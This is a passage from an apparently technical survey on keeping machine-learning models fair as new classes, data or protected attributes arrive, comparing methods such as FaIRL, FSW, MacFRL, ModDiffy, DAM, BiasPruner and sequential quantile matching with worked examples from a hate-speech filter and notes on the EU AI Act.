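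FaIRL uses a form of adversarial removal. A second network, the discriminator, transforms the representations $Z$ into $Z'$ so as to make the rate reduction for gender as large as possible. The main network is trained to make that number small and the rate reduction for profession large. When new professions arrive, it maximizes

$$\Delta R(Z_{\text{new}}, \text{prof.}) - \beta_1 \Delta R(Z'_{\text{new}}, \text{gender}) - \gamma \Delta R(Z_{\text{old}}, \bar{Z}_{\text{old}}) - \beta_2 \Delta R(Z'_{\text{old}}, \text{gender})$$

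The first two terms separate the new professions and hide gender in their representations. The third and fourth terms use a few stored examples of each old profession. $\bar{Z}_{\text{old}}$ contains the previous network's representations of these examples, and the third term is zero when the current network's representations are the same. The fourth term hides gender in the representations of the old examples too, so FaIRL has to store their gender labels.

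Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested this on Biographies, a dataset of short online biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. The network learned five professions in each of the first five stages and three in the sixth and final stage. They kept 20 examples of each profession, or 560 of the 257,000 training texts by the end. The next table shows results after the last stage. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, combined over professions as a root mean square. iCaRL is a replay method without a fairness term. It assigns an input to the class whose average stored representation is closest.

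| Method | Accuracy | True positive gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 97.7% | 9.5 |
| FaIRL, random stored examples | 95.1% | 6.1 |
| FaIRL, examples along each class's main directions | 93.9% | 5.0 |
| FaIRL, examples chosen to cover each class | 94.4% | 4.4 |
| FaIRL, joint training | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| AdS, an adversarial method, joint training | 99.9% | 0.3 |

FaIRL roughly halves iCaRL's gap but is about 3 points less accurate. Its sequential version is about as fair as its joint version, so training in stages seems to do little harm to fairness. But another adversarial method with access to all the data nearly eliminated the gap and was also more accurate. A model owner who can retrain on all the data would do better with that method.

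A separate test measured how well a classifier could recover gender from the finished representations. The leakage scores are probably percentage points above chance, since guessing between two genders is right about half the time. All figures are averages over the stages, with stored examples chosen at random.

| Gender hidden in | Accuracy | Gender leakage | True positive gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
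| Nothing | 91.2% | 43.3 | 12.9 |
| Stored examples only | 94.8% | 42.0 | 9.4 |
| New examples only | 95.9% | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Both | 97.5% | 9.5 | 3.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from hiding gender in the new examples. Doing the same for the stored examples lowers leakage by another 1.8 points. Hiding gender also raised accuracy, which is unusual for a fairness method. Chowdhury and Chaturvedi explain that separating classes tends to spread the representations over all available directions, leaving no room for later classes, and that making the representations of men and women similar keeps them compact.

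Shorter stages made the problem harder. When each stage added two new professions instead of five, average accuracy fell from 97.5% to 89.5% and the gap rose from 3.2 to 4.6 points.

FaIRL did much worse in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, where it reached only 40% accuracy on 25 of the same professions, compared with 82% for joint training. The paper attributes this partly to unstable training, but it also notes that it used a different network from the original and that FaIRL could not be tuned thoroughly because it was the slowest method compared. Accuracy figures from the two studies are not comparable. Even the joint result is far below the 98% to 99.9% in the first table, which Chowdhury and Chaturvedi measured with a separate classifier trained on the finished representations.

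### FSW: choosing which new examples to learn from

Fairness-aware sample weighting (FSW), the method in that second paper, starts from the effect of a single training step on an old group. Training on new data with average gradient $v$ and step size $\eta$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta v$. Let $\ell_G$ be the average loss on group $G$ and $v_G$ its gradient. To first order, the group's loss after the step is

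$$\tilde{\ell}_G = \ell_G(\theta) + v_G \cdot (\theta - \eta v - \theta) = \ell_G(\theta) - \eta \, v_G \cdot v$$

The old group's loss rises when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, as with the race gap under drift. Forgetting becomes unfair when this happens to some groups and not to others. For example, the gap widens if a training step raises the loss of a group the model already serves badly and lowers the loss of one it serves well.

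This tends to happen when new examples resemble one old group but have a different label. In the paper's demonstration, a model that knows two classes learns a third whose examples lie close to the second. The third class's average gradient is at 127° to the second class's gradient and 88° to the first class's. Accuracy falls on the second class and stays almost the same on the first.

The same effect could occur when the platform adds a class for threats. Suppose the filter has two parameters. Harmless posts by white users have the gradient (0, 1) and a loss of 0.40, and harmless posts by Black users have the gradient (1, 0) and a loss of 0.50. The new data contain two threats, one in African-American English with the gradient (−2, 1) and another with the gradient (1, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the filter's losses change as follows.

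| | White users' harmless posts | Black users' harmless posts | Gap | Change in loss on threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | – |
| Both threats count fully | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Only the second threat counts | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.025 |

With equal weights, the filter learns most about threats but gets worse at recognizing harmless posts by Black users. Leaving out the first threat avoids this and lowers the loss for both old groups, but the filter learns much less about threats.

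FSW chooses such weights automatically. Let $w_i$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of new example $i$. The average gradient becomes $v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i v_i$, so every group's predicted loss is a linear function of the weights. In the example, the gap between the two old groups is $0.10 + 0.15 w_1$ and the loss on threats changes by $-0.1 w_1 - 0.025 w_2$. Minimizing the gap plus $\lambda$ times the loss on threats means minimizing

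$$0.10 + 0.15 w_1 + \lambda\,(-0.1 w_1 - 0.025 w_2)$$

The best $w_2$ is 1 for any positive $\lambda$. As accuracy becomes more important, the best $w_1$ stays at 0 until $\lambda$ reaches 1.5, then jumps to 1.

In general, a difference between two losses can be positive or negative, and its absolute value is not linear. FSW therefore writes each difference $r_k$ as $r_k^+ - r_k^-$, where neither part is negative, and minimizes their sum. A difference of −0.2, for example, becomes 0 and 0.2. The solution never leaves both parts above zero, because subtracting the smaller one from both would keep the difference and reduce the sum. With constants $a_k$, $b_k$, $c$ and $e$ calculated from the current losses and gradients, the problem is

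$$\min_{w,\,r^+,\,r^-} \sum_k (r_k^+ + r_k^-) + \lambda (c - e \cdot w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_k^+ - r_k^- = a_k - b_k \cdot w, \;\; 0 \le w_i \le 1, \;\; r_k^+, r_k^- \ge 0$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. FSW solves it once per pass over the data, using only the gradients of the network's last layer to save time. The full fairness loss covers groups in new classes as well as old ones, which makes FSW less likely to ignore one group's examples of a new class, as happened in the small example.

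As in that example, nearly all weights are 0 or 1. On Biased MNIST, a set of digit images in which the background color usually predicts the digit, the method used only about a quarter of the new images in a typical pass.

The ablation compares FSW with the same replay setup in which every new example counts fully. Both keep 32 stored examples per group.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap without weighting | Gap with FSW | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with FSW |
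|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 5.1 | 3.2 | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Types of clothing | 9.2 | 3.9 | 81.0% | 82.4% |
| Biased MNIST | Background colors | 12.6 | 11.9 | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Drug consumption | Men and women | 8.0 | 7.7 | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| Biographies | Men and women | 7.3 | 7.2 | 80.6% | 80.8% |

FSW clearly improves results only on the first two datasets, where the groups are the classes themselves. There, it makes the model about equally good at recognizing sandals and shirts, which has little to do with how the model treats people. In the other three rows, the gap fell by 0.7 points or less, which is within the typical variation between runs. FSW has smaller gaps on these datasets than most of the methods the paper compares it with, but so does the same replay setup without the weighting.

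One reason may be that the linear approximation is least accurate at the start of each stage, when the model has had little training on the new classes. According to the paper, the error shrinks as training continues. A second-order approximation would be more accurate, but it leads to an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient general method is known.

### MacFRL: choosing the order when labels are missing

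CLF, FaIRL and FSW all need correct class labels at every stage. Lian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Agnostic Continual Learning for Sustainable Group Fairness*, study a model that has them only at the first stage. Each later dataset still includes the protected attribute, but its inputs differ from those in earlier datasets. For example, a hiring model learns from labeled marketing applications and must then handle unlabeled engineering ones.

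Their method, MacFRL, learns from the most similar dataset first, in the hope that this prepares the model for the less similar ones:

1. Hold several upcoming datasets in a buffer and compare each with the data retained so far.
2. Take the most similar one and train a representation that predicts the known labels but hides both the protected attribute and which dataset an example came from.
3. Predict labels for the new examples, and add those with confident predictions to the retained data.
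4. Refill the buffer and repeat.

For the second step, let $f$, $D$ and $q$ be classifiers that predict the class label $y$, the dataset $m$ and the protected attribute $p$ from the representation $\phi(x)$. The representation and $f$ minimize

$$\ell(y, f(\phi(x))) - \lambda_1 \big[\ell(m, D(\phi(x))) + \lambda_2\, \ell(p, q(\phi(x)))\big]$$

while $D$ and $q$ are trained to maximize it, by predicting the dataset and the attribute as well as possible.

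MacFRL judges similarity by how deep a network this takes. Each layer makes its own predictions, and layers with lower losses receive more weight. If shallow layers are enough, the new dataset is probably similar to the old data. With $\alpha_l$ as the weight of layer $l$, the method summarizes the weights in one number and picks the dataset with the lowest:

$$Q = -\sum_l l \, \alpha_l \log \alpha_l$$

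$Q$ doesn't always rank the datasets as intended. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three layers, $Q$ is 1.72, and reversing the weights gives 1.87, so MacFRL correctly selects the dataset that needs less depth. But weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.84, and reversing them gives 0.73. MacFRL would then select the dataset that relies mostly on the deepest layer, because $Q$ also falls when the weight is concentrated in a single layer.

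Lian and colleagues report that MacFRL beats its competitors on eight datasets by an average of 12.7% in accuracy, 42.8% in demographic parity and 28.4% in equalized odds. The closest comparison is with UnFaIRL, a version of FaIRL that also has no class labels after the first stage. The table covers the seven two-class datasets and adds the approximate accuracy of always predicting the more common class.

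| Dataset | Always the more common answer | MacFRL accuracy | UnFaIRL accuracy | MacFRL parity gap | UnFaIRL parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| KDD Census-Income | 94% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Bank marketing | 88% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Dutch census | 52% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Diabetes | 54% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 | 4.7 |
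| Law School | 95% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 51% | 63.0% | 60.3% | 21.5 | 22.6 |

MacFRL is slightly more accurate than UnFaIRL on every dataset and has a smaller parity gap on five of the seven. But on four of them, giving everybody the same answer would be more accurate and leave no gap, so MacFRL's small gaps there are weak evidence of a useful fair model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of reordering, because the two methods differ in more than the order of the data.

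The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the bank marketing data, raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.05 to 1 increased the parity gap from 4.6 to 59.8 points.

Choosing the order would not help with a sequence like HateDebias, where all the subsets have the same distribution and only the attribute changes. Postponing a correction on a real platform also leaves a known bias in place for longer.

### Adapting the methods to a new attribute

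The table compares what each method keeps, which labels it needs, and what an owner would have to change to correct gender bias after correcting racial bias.

| Method | Tested on | What it keeps | Labels it needs | Change needed for a new attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF | New attributes | Previous model and 5–10% of each earlier stage, or all of it | Class labels, plus the current attribute if the correction uses it | A loss term for earlier attributes, with their labels |
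| FaIRL | New classes | Previous network and 20 examples per class | Class and attribute for all new and stored examples | A discriminator for each attribute |
| FSW | New classes | 32 examples per group | Class and attribute for all new and stored examples | Loss differences for each attribute in the linear programme |
| MacFRL | New inputs | Confidently labeled examples from earlier stages | Class for the first stage, attribute for every stage | An adversarial classifier for each attribute |

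CLF can already run with a new attribute, and needs the extra loss term only to protect the earlier corrections.

FaIRL would have the same conflict as CLF. When the protected attribute stays fixed, the old representations FaIRL preserves already hide it. After a race stage, they would hide race but could still reveal gender, so the third term of FaIRL's objective would work against the gender correction. Its memory would also be very small, since 20 examples per class is only 40 posts for a two-class filter.

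FSW seems the easiest to adapt. The platform could keep stored posts with race labels and include the race gap in the linear programme next to the gender gap:

$$\min_w \; \big|\tilde{\ell}_{\text{Black}} - \tilde{\ell}_{\text{white}}\big| + \big|\tilde{\ell}_{\text{women}} - \tilde{\ell}_{\text{men}}\big| + \lambda \tilde{\ell}_{\text{new}}$$

The stored posts would supply the first difference and the new posts the second, so the new posts would need no race labels. However, losses measured on only 32 stored posts per group would be unreliable.

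The FSW paper proposes, as future work, defining groups by every combination of attributes. This would also cover intersectional groups, but with two classes and the four attributes of HateDebias, it would require 32 groups and 1,024 stored posts, each labeled for all four attributes.

A platform may also be able to store a description of the bias instead of labeled posts. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) corrects an image model for several known attributes together. It first trains a small encoder for each attribute to extract the features associated with that bias. It then removes the encoders and fine-tunes the rest of the model, penalizing training steps that would bring those features back. A platform could keep the race encoder and apply the same penalty during the gender stage, without race labels. But the encoder would capture race as it appeared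 in the older data, and might miss the bias once the model's representations or users' language had changed.

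## Can each correction be stored separately?

An owner can stop changing the shared weights instead of trying to protect them during later training. The platform would freeze its filter, store the correction for racial bias as a separate component, and later add a second component for gender bias. Training the second component can't overwrite the first, and removing both restores the original filter.

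But every post has to pass through both components, and they may never have trained together. Suppose the components are changes $\delta_r$ and $\delta_g$ to the filter's weights $\theta$, and let $g$ be a smooth version of the race gap. With both in place, the gap is approximately

$$g(\theta + \delta_r + \delta_g) \approx g(\theta) + \Delta_r + \Delta_g + \delta_r^\top H \delta_g$$

$\Delta_r$ is the change in the race gap from the race component alone, and $\Delta_g$ is the gender component's side effect on that gap when used alone. $H$ contains the second derivatives of $g$, which measure how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. In an example where the gap starts at 6 points, the race component removes 4 points and the gender component adds 1. The first three terms then add up to a gap of 3 points. The last term can make the gap larger or smaller, and the owner can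 measure that term only by testing the components together.

FairNet's race and gender modules passed such a test on hate speech, but the gender module was trained second and could adapt to the race module. Independently trained components are harder to combine.

### Sparse changes to the weights

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, tried this with a method called ModDiffy. For each attribute, it learns a list of changes to the model's weights, nearly all of which are zero. The loss has three parts:

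$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

ModDiffy's training loss has three terms. The first keeps the model accurate, the second hides the attribute, for example by adversarial removal, and the third penalizes every nonzero change to the model's weights. For BERT, ModDiffy then keeps only the largest changes, at most 1% of them. All components feed the same final classifier, which forces their representations to stay compatible.

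The two-attribute test used about 200,000 tweets, each labeled with its author's gender and age group. The task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. As in the FaIRL experiments, a separate classifier predicted each attribute from the representations. Leakage here is this classifier's balanced accuracy. Random guessing would give 50% for gender and 20% for the five age groups. The table shows the version of ModDiffy that freezes the original model.

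| Components in use | Task accuracy | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Gender | 93.7% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Age | 93.7% | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Gender and age, trained separately | 92.3% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| One component trained for both | 93.6% | 52.6% | 30.9% |

Adding the age component left the gender correction almost intact, and vice versa. Combining the two lowered task accuracy by about 1.4 points. A single component trained for both attributes avoided that loss and hid gender about 5 points better, so separate training has drawbacks even when the components are compatible.

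A second version trains the original model and the components at the same time. It hid both attributes better, with leakage of 52.8% and 30.2% when both separate components were active. But the original model keeps changing while the components train, so this version doesn't suit a platform that wants to add a correction to a finished filter.

Hauzenberger and colleagues also tested a hate speech classifier, with dialect as a stand-in for race. The component for the frozen model lowered leakage from 93.0% to 66.0%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Retraining all the weights with the same adversarial method lowered leakage only to 84.5%, although the results on this dataset varied considerably between runs.

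### Adapters joined by a trained layer

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, use adapters, small networks inserted between the layers of a frozen language model. Their method, DAM, has three steps:

1. Train one adapter for the task.
2. Train another adapter for each protected attribute, using only the loss that hides this attribute.
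3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer that combines their outputs.

If $v_0$ is the task adapter's output and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the outputs of the debiasing adapters, the fusion layer computes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \alpha_j = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ depend on the input. An owner can also bypass the debiasing adapters for some inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider this useful for searches about pregnancy, where gender may be relevant.

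They used the same tweets as for ModDiffy.

| Method | Task accuracy | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without debiasing | 92.2% | 71.1% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning for both attributes | 92.4% | 52.0% | 27.4% |
| One adapter for the task and both attributes | 89.9% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| DAM, gender only | 92.3% | 52.8% | 28.1% |
| DAM, age only | 92.1% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| DAM, both attributes | 92.4% | 51.6% | 22.0% |

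DAM hid both attributes about as well as it hid either one alone, without losing task accuracy. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that DAM prevents catastrophic forgetting. But the fine-tuned model they compare it with learned both corrections at once, so that model had no earlier correction to forget. They also write that the fine-tuned model failed to remove age information, although its age leakage fell about two-thirds of the way to chance.

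The third step reveals a more serious limit. The fusion layer trains on the task and all the attributes jointly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fusion}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}_i$$

If the platform adds a gender adapter after a race adapter, it has to retrain the layer that combines them, and it needs race labels to protect the race correction. With gender labels alone, the layer could learn to give the race adapter almost no weight, and the correction would be lost even though the adapter was unchanged. DAM therefore moves the risk of forgetting from the adapters to the combining layer.

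Leakage is also a different measure from the false positive gap. Representations that contain no information about race guarantee demographic parity, but not equal false positive rates. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an attribute does not directly ensure that a model works equally well for every group.

### Prompts and transferable weights

A correction can also be stored as a learned prompt. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) introduces GEEP, which freezes a language model and learns prompts that reduce its gender bias. The experiments mainly concern stereotypes about professions, so they don't test whether prompts for gender and race would work together.

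Freezing causes a problem when the model itself needs an update, since a component fits the weights it trained with. BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, provides some evidence that a stored correction can survive an update. It trains a small set of additional weights with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \alpha_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

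The first term makes stereotyped sentences less probable than in the original model. The second trains the model on versions of the sentences that contradict the stereotype, and the third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. If the stereotype score for a category falls below the ideal of 50, the method swaps the two sets of sentences so that the bias doesn't reverse. The second term is needed to preserve language ability. Without it, GPT-2 Large's language modelling score was 57.7 after 1,000 training steps, compared with 93.0 for the full method.

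In the transfer experiment, these weights were trained on the base versions of two models, then added to the instruction-tuned versions without further training. The table gives StereoSet scores.

| | Mistral 7B, stereotypes | Mistral 7B, language | Llama 3 8B, stereotypes | Llama 3 8B, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 65.2 | 89.9 | 66.0 | 91.1 |
| Correction trained on this model | 49.2 | 89.0 | 48.4 | 91.0 |
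| Correction moved from the base model | 53.6 | 89.9 | 50.8 | 89.8 |

The transferred weights removed about three-quarters of the excess stereotyping in Mistral and nearly all of it in Llama. After an ordinary update, a platform could similarly add the old race component to the new filter and measure the gap before training another component.

BiasUnlearn, however, uses one set of weights to correct for gender, profession, race and religion, so an owner can remove the whole correction but cannot remove only the part for religion. According to the paper, adjusting one bias can also change related ones.

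### A separate subnetwork for each task

*BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) reserves part of one network for each new group of diseases in medical images. In this class-incremental setting, the protected attribute stays the same throughout. An extended version, also called *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2025), first examines how bias spreads between stages.

In that experiment, a model learned two skin conditions in the first stage and two others in the second. In the balanced version of a stage, each condition had 200 images of light skin and 200 of dark skin. In the most biased version, one condition had only 100 images of dark skin and the other only 100 of light skin, so skin tone helped predict the diagnosis. All test sets were balanced.

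Bias in the first stage harmed results in the second, an effect Bayasi and colleagues call forward transfer. With sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on the balanced second stage fell from 72.1% to 56.6% when the first stage was biased. The parity ratio, which compares the rates of positive predictions for the two skin tones and equals 1 at parity, fell from 0.98 to 0.69. The biased stage also had a quarter fewer images, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

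Backward transfer occurs when a biased second stage harms what the model learned in a balanced first stage. This lowered first-stage accuracy by 20.6 points with a weak EWC penalty and by 12.7 points with a strong one. The strong penalty made forward transfer worse, however, because it preserved bias from the first stage, so changing the penalty's strength reduces one kind of transfer while increasing the other.

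BiasPruner tries to prevent both by finding the parts of the network that respond most to misleading shortcuts. It first trains the network to become more biased, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p=0.9$ has a multiplier of 0.93, while one with $p=0.1$ has a multiplier of only 0.20. Training therefore concentrates on easy examples, which are more likely to fit a shortcut such as "light skin means malignant".

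The method then sorts the training images into an easy set $E$, which the biased network classifies correctly with high confidence, and a hard set $H$, which it gets wrong. Each unit $n$ of the network produces a map $a_i^n$ of its responses across image $i$. The unit's bias score for a class is

$$S_n = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathrm{Var}(a_i^n) - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \mathrm{Var}(a_i^n)$$

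A high score means the unit responds more strongly to easy images than to hard ones. BiasPruner averages the scores over classes, removes the 60% of units with the highest scores, and fine-tunes the rest with extra weight on hard examples. It needs no labels for skin tone, age or sex.

The remaining units form the subnetwork for that stage and stay frozen. Later stages can use these units but can train only the free ones. When a batch of new images arrives, BiasPruner runs every subnetwork on it and picks the one with the highest total response. This assumes all images in the batch belong to the same stage.

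The main experiments used 114 skin conditions in six stages, seven types of skin lesion in three, and 14 chest conditions in three. The attributes were skin tone, age (under 60, or 60 and over) and sex. PackNet is an earlier method that also freezes a subnetwork for each stage but does not address bias. FairDisCo uses attribute labels and trains a separate model for each stage.

| Method | Skin tone, accuracy | Skin tone, parity ratio | Age, accuracy | Age, parity ratio | Sex, accuracy | Sex, parity ratio |
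|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 22.1% | 0.05 | 41.6% | 0.20 | 23.1% | 0.25 |
| EWC | 32.4% | 0.21 | 77.2% | 0.56 | 41.7% | 0.56 |
| PackNet | 41.4% | 0.15 | 80.8% | 0.62 | 45.8% | 0.59 |
| Separate ordinary models | 47.2% | 0.19 | 84.1% | 0.61 | 41.7% | 0.73 |
| BiasPruner | 51.2% | 0.33 | 85.8% | 0.64 | 50.7% | 0.82 |
| BiasPruner, random pruning | 50.8% | 0.33 | 84.2% | 0.64 | 49.8% | 0.81 |
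| BiasPruner, no extra weight on hard examples | 48.1% | 0.25 | 79.2% | 0.58 | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| FairDisCo | 54.8% | 0.47 | 89.3% | 0.68 | 53.8% | 0.86 |

BiasPruner was more accurate and closer to parity than the ordinary continual learning methods on all three datasets. But removing units at random worked nearly as well as removing them by bias score. The extra weight on hard examples contributed much more, so most of the fairness gain probably comes from the fine-tuning rather than finding biased units. FairDisCo did better in every column, which suggests that attribute labels are still useful.

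The accuracy gap between skin tones also remained wide. BiasPruner's accuracy ranged from 43.5% for the third of six tones to 58.4% for the darkest, a gap of 14.9 points. PackNet's gap was 16 points, and its accuracy was lowest for the darkest tone, at 31.9%. BiasPruner's main improvement over PackNet was higher accuracy for the worst-served tone.

A platform couldn't apply this design directly to a sequence of bias attributes. A picture of a skin lesion needs only the subnetwork for its own group of diseases, but a post by a Black woman needs both the race and gender corrections, so choosing one subnetwork would leave the other bias uncorrected.

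### Matching quantiles

Separate corrections are easier to combine if they change only the model's final score. One such method matches people who have the same rank within their own groups and averages their scores. Suppose three white applicants have scores of 80, 60 and 40, and three Black applicants have scores of 70, 30 and 20. Averaging the scores at each rank gives 75, 45 and 30. Both groups now have these three scores, so any cutoff selects the same share of each. The order of applicants within each group stays the same.

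In general, let $F_a(s)$ be the share of group $a$ with a score of at most $s$, $Q_b(u)$ the score at rank $u$ in group $b$, and $p_b$ that group's share of the population. The new score for a person in group $a$ is

$$s' = \sum_b p_b \, Q_b\big(F_a(s)\big)$$

This approach is called optimal transport, after the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible, measured here by the average squared change in the scores. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, the new scores have the lowest squared error of any that satisfy demographic parity.

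Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) extend this to several attributes in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*. They prove that an owner can correct the attributes one after another, in any order, and get the same final scores. Suppose the earlier pool of 10 white men, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 10 Black women has median scores of 80, 50, 60 and 30, respectively.

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
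|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original median | 80 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Race first, within each gender | 56 | 56 | 54 | 54 |
| Then gender | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Gender first, within each race | 64 | 46 | 64 | 46 |
| Then race | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

In the second row, the score for men is (10 × 80 + 40 × 50)/50 = 56. Both orders end at 55, the average over all 100 applicants, and the same calculation works at all the other ranks. The order affects only the intermediate scores. A white woman at the median would drop to 54 if the employer stopped after correcting for race, but rise to 64 if it stopped after correcting for gender. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions of US incomes, where correcting for race alone lowered the average prediction for women outside the minority group.

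The theorem applies only to demographic parity, and Hu and colleagues leave equalized odds as an open question. The platform's target concerns false positives, so the platform would have to match scores among harmless posts only, and it doesn't know which new posts are harmless. The theorem also requires the model to produce a single score per person, without ties. *EquiPy*, the software for this method, breaks ties by adding a little random noise. The attributes must have distinct categories, and the owner has to know everyone's category.

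The most important condition is that each step must work within groups defined by the attributes still to be corrected. For race and gender, the proof first averages across races within each gender, then across genders in the whole population. The paper's main text and *EquiPy* instead define each step using one attribute alone, which the proof does not cover.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the four groups are equally large, the scores of Black men and white women are spread evenly between 50 and 100, and those of white men and Black women between 0 and 50. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants then all have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. A step that looks only at race changes nothing, and neither does one that looks only at gender, so the gap between the four groups remains. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. The procedure in the proof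 would instead give all four groups scores between 25 and 75.

One-attribute steps can also partly undo an earlier correction. In the earlier *EquiPy* example, which uses US census data, the ethnicity gap fell from 0.437 to 0.047, then rose to 0.073 after the correction for sex. The two gaps together still fell from 0.783 to 0.106, so the shortcut can work well. The example doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the shortcut and how much from estimating the distributions from limited data.

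The exact version requires the platform to have gender labels already at the race stage. If those labels arrive later, the first step can't follow the theorem. The platform could then return to the original scores and average over all the groups at once, but that would be a joint correction rather than a new component added to an old one.

### What separate storage costs

The four methods with a distinct component for each attribute or task differ in what they require.

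| Method | Labels needed for a new component | Person's group needed for each decision | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModDiffy, frozen model | Task and new attribute | No | Up to 1% of the model's weights per attribute |
| DAM | Task and all attributes | No | One set of adapters per attribute |
| BiasPruner | Task | No | One run through the network per task |
| Quantile matching, exact version | All attributes | Yes, for all attributes | One score distribution per intersectional group |

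Storage is a minor problem for ModDiffy. In the version that trained everything in parallel, the gender component for the tweets changed 0.01% of BERT's 110 million weights, or about 11,000, while the age component changed the full 1%. DAM is larger, with about 25 million trainable weights. BiasPruner's network has a fixed size, so it can run out of free units. If each stage kept a random 40% of the units, only about 5% would be free after six stages.

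Quantile matching requires little storage and no task labels, but it needs each person's race and gender for every decision. A platform could infer race from profile pictures, as Huang and colleagues did for research, but errors would place some people in the wrong score distribution. If a new profile picture changed someone's inferred race, the same post could also receive a different score.

The method is unreliable for small groups, even when the labels are correct. If the employer has only ten earlier applications from Black women, the estimated rank of a typical new applicant among them has a standard error of about 16 percentile points. An applicant who belongs at the 50th percentile could easily be ranked at the 34th or the 66th, and so receive a much lower or higher score.

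*EquiPy* presents one-attribute steps as a way around this problem, since they compare all women with all men instead of splitting the data into many combinations. This makes the estimates more stable, but the result may then depend on the order of the steps. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for many attributes remains difficult. With about 600,000 records, correcting income predictions for two attributes lowered the summed gap from 0.354 to 0.009. On a dataset with ten attributes and 4,464 records, a summed gap of 1.05 remained. With two values per attribute, that dataset would average only about four records per intersectional group.

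## What does it take to add a fairness target to a deployed system?

Suppose the platform has already corrected its filter for racial bias and now adds a target of at most 3 points for the gender gap in false positives. It needs labels to measure and correct that gap, and it has to check that the correction doesn't bring back the race gap.

### Where new targets come from

An audit can find a gap that overall performance hides. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a widely deployed algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need and gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Its aggregate metrics did not reveal the problem. An audit that finds no gap is harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues point out that there may be none, but the audit may also have examined the wrong features or included too few people from the group to detect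 one.

A gap can also appear when the users change and the filter stays the same. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts in standard English and 12% of those with a lot of slang. If half of men's and half of women's harmless posts contain a lot of slang, both groups have a false positive rate of 8%. If younger men then join and the share of slang-heavy posts among men's harmless posts rises to 75%, the men's rate becomes 10%, 2 points higher than the women's.

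The law can change too, as the EU's AI Act did in July 2026. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to detect and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also replaced Article 10(5), the rule on using sensitive data to find and correct bias, with a broader Article 4a.

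A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A large debiasing update could therefore bring an old hiring tool under the Act. The duty to correct bias does not specify a measure or tolerance, so the owner still has to turn it into a fairness target.

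### Which labels the platform needs

The new target concerns gender, but the platform also needs race labels to check the earlier correction.

| Job | Hate labels | Gender labels | Race labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gender gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train the gender correction | Yes | Usually | With methods that actively protect the race correction |
| Check the race gap afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
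| Check combinations such as Black women | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same posts |

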